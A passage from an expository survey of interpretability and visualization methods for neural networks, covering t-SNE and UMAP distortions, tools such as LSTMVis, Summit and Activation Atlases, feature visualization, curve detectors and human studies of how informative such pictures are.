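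The evidence still supports the claim that translation models share part of their representation across languages, and share more between related ones. Whether the shared part produces zero-shot translation is a separate question. Johnson and colleagues intervened on the choice of target language, but not on the shared representation. They blended the markers for two target languages, and the output usually switched from one to the other at around half and half. Testing the interlingua would require activation patching, for example replacing the vectors from a Japanese sentence with those from its Korean equivalent and checking whether the English translation stays the same. In early 2026, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* still noted that most earlier studies had looked at representations in isolation and gave less attention to how they help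 transfer knowledge between languages.

### The elephant and the single-cell plots

The sharpest dispute about t-SNE and UMAP comes from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and use the plots to look for cell types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets of neighbours was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 neighbours in common. They also merged two datasets using two different methods. Both methods mixed the cells from the two datasets about equally well in the original space, but UMAP showed them mixed for one method and separate for the other.

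Chari and Pachter argued that such pictures are arbitrary by training a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not meant to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, more than 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of its own type, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. The cell types in these datasets came from clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test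 on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

This answers the elephant argument, though not all of the criticism. Even by the reply's own numbers, the plots kept fewer than 40% of each cell's exact neighbours. A viewer can often trust that a cell sits among others of its type, but not that the dots beside it are its nearest neighbours in the original data. Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, dispute whether exact neighbours are the right measure at all. Both sides of the main exchange accept that the plots distort distances and should not be used for further calculations, but they differ on exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, provided that researchers then test the hypotheses on the original data.

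### Misuse in visual analytics

Warnings have had limited effect on practice, even among specialists in visualization. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers from visual analytics, a field that combines interactive graphics with computation. The papers used t-SNE in 75 cases and UMAP in 31, and 44% gave no reason for their choice. Jeon and colleagues judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for judging distances between points, the separation of labelled classes, or how far apart or how dense clusters are. Papers often used them for these purposes anyway, even after *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* appeared.

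The review counts mismatches between method and task, so it does not show how many conclusions were wrong. It also leaves out settings such as perplexity, because almost none of the papers reported them. About half the uses of PCA and a similar method, multidimensional scaling, were mismatches too. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE in biology, chemistry, physics and business, where researchers often used projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore.

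Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why misuse continues. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, and four of the 12 did so without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they feared reviewers would object to a less familiar method.

### Practical safeguards

Jeon and colleagues advise choosing a projection method that suits the task, such as PCA for studying distances and t-SNE or UMAP for studying neighbours. The next step is to choose a distortion measure that matches the claim. Recall is a suitable measure for claims about individual neighbours. It is the share of a point's *k* nearest neighbours that remain among its *k* nearest in the drawing. If *k* = 10 and recall is 0.3, seven of the original ten are no longer among the ten nearest. For claims about the layout of groups, one can compare the distances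 between group averages before and after projection. Some tools mark badly placed points on the plot itself, and *t-viSNE* (2020) is an interactive system for assessing t-SNE plots.

Patterns in the plot should also persist when the settings change. For t-SNE, this means trying several perplexities, all smaller than the number of points, and several random starts, with enough steps for the plot to stop changing. Clusters with pinched shapes often mean that the run stopped too early. Projecting random data of the same size and dimension with the same settings gives an idea of how much apparent structure the method itself creates. Faster software makes these comparisons easier but does not reduce the distortion. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), a more recent interactive tool, can draw millions of points in real time and link them to charts of their other properties, but it still projects them onto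 two dimensions.

Patterns in the plot need checking in the original space. If two groups look separate, a classifier trained on the full vectors should distinguish them on new examples. If a word seems to have moved closer to another, the distance between their full vectors should have shrunk. The Projector's neighbour list is the quickest check, since it takes one click and does not depend on the projection.

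## LSTMVis and the visual analytics systems for deep learning

The Embedding Projector shows which items have similar vectors, but not which units make them similar. Researchers in visual analytics have built systems that address such questions by linking activations to the associated words, images and predictions. An early example is LSTMVis, which a group at Harvard released in June 2016.

In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) studied recurrent networks, the usual design for language before the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and computes a running vector *h*ₜ = RNN(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁) from the new word *x*ₜ and the previous vector *h*ₜ₋₁. A recurrent language model predicts the next word from *h*ₜ. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that holds information over longer distances. It updates each coordinate of its memory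 separately, so rotating the space would change its behaviour, unlike in a transformer's residual stream. It therefore makes sense to examine each coordinate alone, as a unit. Earlier researchers had used static charts to find units that tracked open brackets or web addresses. Strobelt and colleagues wanted to know whether these networks also learn about phrases and grammar.

### From one phrase to fifty matches

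LSTMVis plots each unit's activation as a line above the words of the text. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool finds the units whose activation stays at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require these units to be below the threshold on the word before or after, which removes units that are active nearly all the time.

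The tool then searches the dataset, often more than a million words, for other spans with a similar pattern. If *S*₁ is the set of units from the user's phrase and *S*₂ is the set that stays on throughout another span, LSTMVis ranks the span by the number of units in both sets, |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂|. When two spans tie, the one with fewer units outside *S*₁ comes first. For example, suppose *S*₁ = {3, 17, 42, 90}. If *S*₂ is {3, 17, 42} for one span and {3, 17, 42, 55, 61} for another, both spans share three units with *S*₁, but the first ranks higher because it has no units outside *S*₁.

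LSTMVis shows the 50 best matches in rows, and the user can colour their words by an annotation such as part of speech. If nearly all the matches are noun phrases, the selected units may track noun phrases. The search does not use the annotations, so this agreement is evidence for that interpretation. But the user cannot tell from these matches how many other noun phrases lack the pattern. The method also treats a unit with a strongly negative value as off, although it may carry as much information as a positive one. And a user who keeps adjusting the phrase and the threshold is likely to find some pattern by chance.

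### Brackets, phrases, DNA and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried LSTMVis on an artificial language whose structure they knew. Its strings contain brackets nested up to four deep and digits that give the current depth, as in "(1(2)1)". They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol, then selected "(4" at the fourth level. Several units stayed on across the selection, and the tool matched it to other fourth-level passages of various lengths. This result is plausible, since a network can't predict the digits well without tracking the depth. LSTMVis also indicates which units may do the tracking.

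In the second case, the researchers trained a language model with 650 units per layer on ordinary English from the Penn Treebank, which includes Wall Street Journal articles. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches they show were noun phrases, beginning with different words. When they selected a span starting with "has invited", the matches were verb phrases. The model had received no grammatical labels, so it seemed to have learned the distinction from predicting words.

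Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis, so they checked it separately. They computed the set of active units for every multi-word phrase that human annotators had marked, and plotted these sets using PCA. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups, and the projection cannot have created the gap between them because PCA never increases distances. This is better evidence than the 50 matches because it includes phrases the search might have missed.

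The separation could still have a simpler cause. English noun phrases often contain "the" or "a", and verb phrases often contain "has" or "will", so units that respond to particular words could produce much the same plot. Comparing the plot with one made from the words alone would help rule this out. One could separately test whether the model uses these units by ablating them and checking whether its predictions get worse where a noun phrase ends.

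The most practical findings came from a biologist who contacted the team after the release. His model was trained on 2.3 billion base pairs of DNA to predict where proteins bind to it. In LSTMVis he noticed that one layer used very few of its units and that another contained artefacts from a misaligned convolutional layer. Both observations concern the activations themselves, so he needed no theory about what any unit means. They helped him plan later experiments.

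Single units were easiest to interpret in music. The team trained a model on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and found units that switched on at the start of a common progression, such as I–V–vi–IV, and off when it resolved. In text and DNA, they rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They supported the chord finding with chosen examples and did not report how often each unit switched on elsewhere.

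### Systems for other jobs

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed *ActiVis* for engineers at Facebook, who needed to understand models trained on up to billions of examples. They developed it in sessions with more than 15 employees and deployed it on the company's machine learning platform. Its main view is a table with a column for each unit and a row for each example or group of examples, where darker circles mean stronger activation. A group's row shows averages, so a unit that is fully on for half the group looks the same as one that is half on for every example. Some of the researchers warned that such summaries could mislead, and the designers added a t-SNE plot of the individual examples. In one demonstration, a model that sorts questions by type mistakes "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" for a request for a description. The user groups all questions that start with "What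 is", sees no clear pattern in the group's row and concludes that the model may not have learned to tell these questions apart.

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) helps developers trace translation errors by dividing the process into five stages. Three are the encoder, the decoder and the attention between them, as in Google's translation system. In the fourth, the model gives every possible next word a probability. In the fifth, beam search looks for the best complete sentence while keeping only the *K* most promising partial translations at each step. In the paper's main example, a model translated a German sentence as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out *dunkel* ("dark"). The user checks each stage in turn. The encoder's vector for *dunkel* lies close to vectors from similar uses of the word in the training data. The decoder's vectors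 have neighbours that lead to "dark" or "darker", and attention points to *dunkel*. The model gives "dark" almost as high a probability as "to", but beam search never includes it in the search tree.

The user can then click on "dark" to force it into the sentence, and the model completes the translation correctly. No picture of the model's activations could establish that it can do this once it has the missing word. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was too narrow and that a larger *K* would probably have worked. The click alone doesn't prove this, because the correct sentence might still have a lower total score than the wrong one. In that case, a wider search would reject it too, and the problem would be the model's probabilities. Rerunning the search with a larger *K* would settle the question. Seq2Seq-Vis also lets the user intervene inside the model by overwriting attention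 weights.

*Summit* covers a whole dataset at once. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) applied it to the image classifier InceptionV1 and ImageNet's 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. For each image, the system finds the highest activation of every channel and records the strongest few channels in each layer. It then counts how often each channel is recorded for a given class. It uses a similar count to find which channels contribute most to each channel in the next layer. A graph algorithm selects the most important channels and links, which form a diagram of the class.

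In the diagram for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the early layers had channels for fingers, hands and people, and the first fish channels appeared only in a middle layer. The researchers found that most of the training photographs show a person holding the fish. They then examined the lionfish, which people avoid holding because of its venomous spines, and found no channels for people. They concluded that the model uses its people detectors to represent the tench.

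The photographs show that people and tench appear together in the data, but not that the classifier relies on the people. Channels that respond to hands would be active on these photographs whether or not the classification depended on those channels. The lionfish comparison doesn't settle this, because the channels would be inactive without hands in the picture in either case. A direct test would be to cover the hands, or ablate the channels, and measure how far the probability of "tench" falls. Hohman and colleagues found that strong activation can be a poor guide to importance. Five channels ranked highly in many classes although they responded to irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image, so the researchers had to exclude them and redo the analysis.

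*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026), which does include an ablation, shows how well each layer of an image model separates classes. It uses a scatterplot, a table of how many active channels two images share, and a heatmap that ranks channels by how differently they respond to the selected classes. In the scatterplot for ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, a few points lay far from the rest, and the researchers opened them and found pictures of tigers. For the ablation, they removed channels from one late layer of InceptionV3 according to the heatmap's ranking and tested the model on 50,000 images. With 74% of the channels removed, the model scored 0.498, compared with 0.500 before, a difference within the variation between runs.

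The layer can lose most of its channels without harm, but the heatmap may not be needed to choose which ones to remove. In a comparison on another network, two standard pruning methods that use no visualization did about as well. Comparing the heatmap's ranking with random removal would show how much the ranking contributes.

### Users, questions and techniques

Hohman and colleagues' 2018 survey organizes this field by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. In a typical case, model developers (who) plot the activations of an image network (what) with t-SNE (how) after training (when) to interpret what it has learned (why) for a task such as urban planning (where). The survey divides users into developers, people who apply existing models, and non-experts. The LSTMVis team had proposed similar roles: architects, who design networks; trainers, who apply known designs to new data;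 and end users.

La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, adopted the roles of architect, trainer and end user. They collected 196 papers and kept 67 interactive systems that aim to explain a network's behaviour, leaving out teaching tools and tools that only monitor performance. They grouped the systems by the kind of explanation each offers, and some belong to more than one group.

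| Kind of explanation | Question | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input affected this prediction? | 40 |
| Learned features | What do particular units or layers recognize? | 22 |
| Model behaviour | How does the model react to a set of similar inputs? | 13 |
| Counterfactuals | What small change to the input would change the prediction? | 8 |
| Examples | Which other inputs does the model treat as similar? | 7 |

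In attribution, "feature" means a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, but a learned feature is something that a unit or layer detects. Most systems use familiar charts, including heatmaps, node-link diagrams, and t-SNE scatterplots. Some newer systems, such as exBERT and AttentionViz, extend the same methods to transformers. exBERT searches a corpus for similar tokens and attention heads, and AttentionViz plots the vectors that heads compare when they compute attention.

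### How researchers evaluate the systems

In the 67 papers that La Rosa and colleagues surveyed, the most common form of evaluation is the usage scenario, in which the designers describe how someone might use their system. Few of the papers contain a quantitative user study. Outsiders would also have trouble repeating most of the analyses, since 42 of the papers came without a demonstration or source code.

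When designers study users, they usually ask whether the tool is helpful. Kahng and colleagues had three Facebook employees each use ActiVis on their own models for an hour. One of them noticed that some units never activated and decided to change the training settings, but the paper does not report whether the new model was better. LSTMVis had about 5,600 visitors in its first week and 19,500 page views after 300 days. Only 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those used only the datasets from the introductory video. These figures measure interest in the tool, not whether its users reached correct conclusions.

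The ChannelExplorer study came closer to testing users' conclusions. Nine graduate students spent an hour looking for confusable images, layers that separate classes badly and channels that don't help. The researchers list success rate as a measure, but they write that there is "no single correct outcome expected" and mainly report how far the students agreed. All nine picked a similar range of layers and suggested that retraining these might improve accuracy, but nobody tested this. The researchers did test the choice of channels by removing every one the students had selected, and performance did not change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heatmap had already sorted the channels and all the students chose from the bottom half.

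Across these systems, researchers usually check claims about data, such as whether a photograph shows a tiger, because doing so takes only a moment. Claims about how the network works need an experiment, but researchers often settle for a plausible explanation instead. The 2018 survey called for better studies of usability and usefulness, but a tool can score well on both and still lead people to false beliefs.

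Data scientists misread such tools even when the charts are fairly simple. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular tools. One displays a generalized additive model, which makes predictions by adding up a separate curve for each input. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The researchers observed 11 data scientists using the tools to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed 197. Data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Neither tool shows the inside of a neural network, but the charts in LSTMVis and Summit are more complicated, so they are probably misread at least as often.

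As one remedy, La Rosa and colleagues call for systems that help users confirm hypotheses as well as explore, by changing either the input or the model. In their survey, 37 systems only let people look, 20 let them edit the input and 10 let them change the model, for example by switching off units. Only six supported verification as well as exploration. None of the 22 systems for examining learned features offered what-if analysis. Without it, claims about what a unit contributes, like Summit's account of the tench, are hard to test.

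## Feature visualization: images synthesized to excite one unit

Summit's account of the tench was limited by its use of real photographs, which can't separate two things that usually appear together. The same problem arises with single units. Dog faces nearly always include eyes, so a unit that is active on pictures of dogs may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Feature visualization synthesizes an image that excites the unit instead of searching for one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argued that this separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them. If eyes alone activate the unit, the optimization doesn't favor adding the rest of the dog.

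### Activation maximization

The underlying algorithm, activation maximization, works like training with the roles of weights and input exchanged. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image *x* to raise the activation *a*(*x*) of one unit:

*x* ← *x* + η∇*a*(*x*)

The gradient ∇*a*(*x*) gives the rate at which the activation changes as each pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes it, and η sets the step size. The procedure starts from random noise and repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

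If a unit only takes a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is the list of its weights. Every step adds the same pattern, and the image turns into a picture of the weights, bright where they are positive and dark where they are negative. For a unit in a deeper layer, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the result can depend on the starting noise.

The researcher also has to decide what to maximize. A convolutional channel has an activation at every position, and the researcher can maximize the activation at one position or across the whole channel. For an output class, the choice is between the class's probability and the score from which the network computes it. Olah and his co-authors got better pictures from the score, perhaps because the easiest way to make "dog" more probable is often to make every other class less probable. DeepDream maximizes the sum of the squared activations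 of an entire layer, which strengthens whatever the layer already responds to in the image.

### What each regularizer adds

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 with very little constraint on the image. They hoped the result would be a good first approximation of what a unit does, but doubted that units in higher layers would have simple pictures once the images got large. In networks trained on photographs, the bare algorithm produces fine, meaningless noise that activates the unit strongly. This noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Layers that skip or pool pixels cause part of the noise by leaving a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

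Most later progress came from regularizers, which steer the optimizer towards more natural images. Some subtract a penalty, so the optimizer maximizes *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*), where *R* is large for unnatural images and λ sets the penalty's strength. Others change the image between steps or limit which images the optimizer can reach. The table is based on *Feature Visualization*.

| Method | How it works | What it adds | Drawback |
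|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Removes fine noise | Weakens real edges too |
| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step | Keeps patterns that survive small movements | Works best together with a frequency penalty |
| Learned prior | Favours images that a model trained on photographs rates as likely or can generate | Gives the most realistic pictures | Hides which parts come from the prior |
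| Preconditioning | Adjusts frequencies and uncorrelated colours instead of single pixels | Gives clearer pictures in fewer steps | May also favour some solutions over others |

A simple frequency penalty *R* is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of eight pixels, the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 7, while the clean edge 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The penalty mainly discourages noise, but it also discourages edges, because a uniform grey row has a penalty of 0. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced this kind of penalty in 2015, and Nguyen and colleagues used blurring in the same year.

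DeepDream, also from 2015, added random shifts and worked at several scales. Shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so a pattern that raises the activation at one step may lower it at the next, while a larger shape such as a wheel hardly changes. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the optimizer to pictures that an image generator could produce. The results looked much more like photographs, but a viewer could no longer tell whether a realistic detail mattered to the unit or came from the generator.

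Olah and his co-authors combined preconditioning with random transformations. They optimized each image for 2,560 steps, and at each step they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again by up to eight pixels. They placed all these methods on a spectrum by how tightly each constrains the image. With no constraint the result is noise, and with the tightest constraint the method is equivalent to searching a dataset, where misleading correlations return. A feature visualization therefore depends on the regularizer as well as the unit.

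A single image can also show too little of what activates a unit, so the same article generates several at once and rewards them for differing from one another. In one case the ordinary method drew two eyes under downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the authors concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur. Photographs that activate the unit were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, rewarding variety can add unrelated details such as stray eyes.

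Images synthesized to excite another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. No single image describes such a unit, and Olah and his co-authors took such units as a sign that individual units may be the wrong parts to study.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The most thorough test of an inference from these pictures concerns ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that feature visualization produced a curve at a different angle for each unit, and still produced curves when they optimized for varied images. They inferred that the units detect curves, and set out what should follow. Curves themselves should cause the activation, rather than something that tends to occur with them. The units should respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures,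 have no important second function, and together cover every angle.

Feature visualization could not establish all of this, because it shows only what activates a unit most, and a unit might also respond more weakly to something quite different. Cammarata and colleagues therefore examined how one of the ten units responds to ordinary photographs, and found that it was active in 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into those with a suitable curve, an imperfect one, a curve at a very different angle, or no curve.

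When the unit was strongly active, the patch nearly always contained a curve. But strong activations were rare, and most of the patches that Cammarata labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output.

They attribute the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and they have some evidence for the labelling errors. When they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to see what had driven the unit, they often found a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. But the claim that the unit has no second function rests on one author's labels and on pictures made by the same method that first suggested the curves.

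Cammarata and colleagues have much stronger evidence that curves cause the activation. They drew plain curves with varied angles and radii, and the best drawings raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Photographs alone might suggest a clock detector, since many of those that activate the unit most show clocks. As a curve turned away from one unit's preferred angle, that unit's activation fell and another's rose. Color and fill made little difference. Drawings of angles partially activated the units, more so when the corners were rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

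In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether they understood how the network computes these activations. They worked out the method from the weights, then built a network by hand that used the same method without training. Its curve units responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and angles. This is good evidence about how the network can detect curves, but it doesn't show how much the classifier depends on the curve units. Measuring that would require ablation. In other work, removing the units most selective for a class has not consistently made networks worse at recognizing that class.

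The ten units do not cover every angle, contrary to the earlier claim. Cammarata and colleagues had already noticed gaps, which they thought units that respond to two angles at once might help fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. These models are trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The paper found curve detectors in the gaps that the survey of single units had missed, and it split some polysemantic units into simpler parts.

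### Image edits predicted from the Activation Atlas

A picture of one unit shows little about how units work together. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) made pictures of whole activation vectors. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the vector, several hundred numbers long, for one random patch of each. They used UMAP to place these vectors on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and synthesized an image for each average. The result looks like a map, with regions of animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit.

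Each cell also has a label for the class it most supports. For an activation vector *h* and a class with score *s*, the estimated contribution is *h* · ∇*s*, where the gradient ∇*s* shows how the score changes as each number in *h* grows. This estimate treats the later layers as linear, which is exact only for the last layer before the scores.

The atlas inherits the distortions of UMAP. A path across it from sand to water looks smooth, but Carter and colleagues don't know what route it takes through the original space. The choice of grid matters too, because averaging can hide a small group of unusual vectors. Clustering the original vectors would have avoided some of these problems, but Carter and colleagues found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

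They then used the atlas to predict the effects of changing an image. They arranged cells by whether each supports "snorkel" or "scuba diver" more strongly. The scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They inferred that the network uses the same detectors for locomotives and air tanks, and that adding something similar to a photograph of a snorkeller should push the answer towards "scuba diver", which it did. The cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to mix a shark's teeth with the red stitching on a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

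The researchers then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. About two in five images switched to the predicted class, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise, to check that the effect did not come merely from covering part of the original object.

Summit's account of the tench lacked this kind of test. The atlas suggested a specific and unexpected change, and the change often worked. However, the test images came from the same training set as the atlas, so the success rate on new photographs may differ. Carter and colleagues also chose comparisons that looked promising, and they report that some icons have no effect. Noise is a weak control. A patch showing some other striking object would have tested whether the network responds to baseballs in particular or to any sharp, colourful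 insert. A successful edit shows that changing the input changes the final answer, but not that one detector inside the network handles both stitching and teeth. Testing that would require changing the activations themselves.

### What people can predict from the pictures

The researchers who made these discoveries had years of practice at reading feature visualizations. In *Exemplary natural images explain CNN activations better than state-of-the-art feature visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much other people could learn from them. (A CNN is a convolutional network.) Participants saw example images that activate a unit as strongly as possible and others that activate it as weakly as possible, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthesized and 92% when they were real photographs,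 where guessing would give 50%.

That task did not test whether feature visualizations help people separate causes from correlations, the main advantage that Olah and his co-authors had claimed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a uniform square over part of it. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, if the photograph shows a dog and the unit responds to eyes, someone who knows what the unit responds to should choose the copy in which the dog's eyes are visible.

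The researchers sampled units from nine layers and recruited 50 online participants for each of five conditions. Four groups saw nine reference images for the unit, and the fifth saw none. The two lead authors also took the test to show how well people who fully understood the task could do.

| Reference images | Online participants | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
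| Strongly activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract reports 68% accuracy with feature visualizations. Participants did significantly better with them than with no reference images, but no better than with other kinds of reference images. Two simple rules that required no knowledge of the unit came close, at 63% each. One was to always choose the copy that left the main object visible, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

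The scores are low partly because the task is hard. Squares of a fixed size cannot isolate a small or oddly shaped cause, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Accuracy also varied greatly between units. People did well on a unit that was clearly selective for yellow and black, but little better than guessing on many others. Research articles tend to show the easy units, so readers may overestimate how informative a typical picture is. Still, if synthesized images isolated causes better than photographs do, people should have scored higher with them on the same task, and they did not.

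Newer networks have not made the pictures more useful. In *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applied the earlier kind of test to nine vision models. People did not find units easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on larger datasets, and none of the newer models did better than InceptionV1, from 2014.

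### A sanity check across layers

Human accuracy depends on the viewer as well as the picture. There is a precedent for testing the picture itself in work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a prediction. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some kinds of saliency map hardly changed, so those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

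In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues devised a comparable check for feature visualization. If an image synthesized to excite the output unit "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. If it reaches a high "cat" score through largely different units, it is a poor guide to how the network handles real cats.

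They chose output units because there is no doubt about what these should respond to. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random, synthesized ten images for each and recorded the activations in every layer of InceptionV1. To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two images put a layer's activations in the same order from lowest to highest, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For each layer they computed three averages: *s*₁ between photographs of the same class, *s*₀ between photographs of different classes, and *s* between synthesized images and photographs of the same class. They rescaled the result as

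(*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

A value of 1 means that the synthesized cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if *s*₁ = 0.40, *s*₀ = 0.30 and *s* = 0.31, the result would be 0.1.

The values stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Low values in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a useful picture of a cat may have unusual colours or textures. But the low values extend into middle layers, where Olah and his co-authors had described units that respond to parts of objects. A picture that shows what the network uses to recognize cats should activate those units as images of real cats do.

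Because synthesized images look nothing like photographs, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail the check. They replaced the photographs in the two baselines with pictures from two other datasets, one with the same classes as ImageNet but on which standard models lose about 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, and one containing only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled one another far more than the synthesized images resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore cannot explain the result, though synthesized images may be much stranger than either dataset.

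Photographs of one class also share backgrounds and layouts, which a good feature visualization might rightly leave out, so a value well below 1 on this check would not prove that the visualization is bad. A value near 0 is harder to explain this way. A misleading picture could also pass the check. If every cow in the training data stood on grass and a unit responded only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would do so. Geirhos and colleagues ran the check only on output units, so it is not evidence against the pictures of curve detectors, which are just a few layers from the pixels and have independent support from drawings.

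### Why the extremes do not determine a function

Geirhos and colleagues argue that activation maximization has a deeper problem, which would remain even if a better regularizer made the synthesized images look more like photographs. The method searches for the input that maximizes a function, or minimizes it if the sign is reversed, and these two points show little about how the function behaves elsewhere.

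A unit with a single input *x* between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of one pixel, is enough to demonstrate this. Take two possible units:

*A*(*x*) = 0.2*x* + 1.6 ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

*B*(*x*) = 1.8*x* − 1.6 ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

| *x* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*(*x*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| *B*(*x*) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both units reach their minimum of 0 at a black pixel and their maximum of 1 at a white one, so a perfect optimizer produces identical pictures for the two. At medium grey, however, *A* is nearly off and *B* is nearly fully on. A viewer who sees only the pictures must predict the same activation for both units, so the prediction will be off by at least 0.4 for one of them. Making the bends sharper can bring this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

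An error of 0.5 is no better than what can be guaranteed without the pictures, since someone who knows only the highest and lowest values can guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem states that for neural networks, among other kinds of function, no way of reading the two extreme inputs guarantees a smaller error. Geirhos and colleagues also considered the easier goal of saying only whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Here too, the correct answers for *A* and *B* at medium grey are opposite. The table shows which assumptions about a function would guarantee success.

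| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they predict *f*(*x*), even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimizes an average loss | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate *L* | No | Only if *L* is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
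| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

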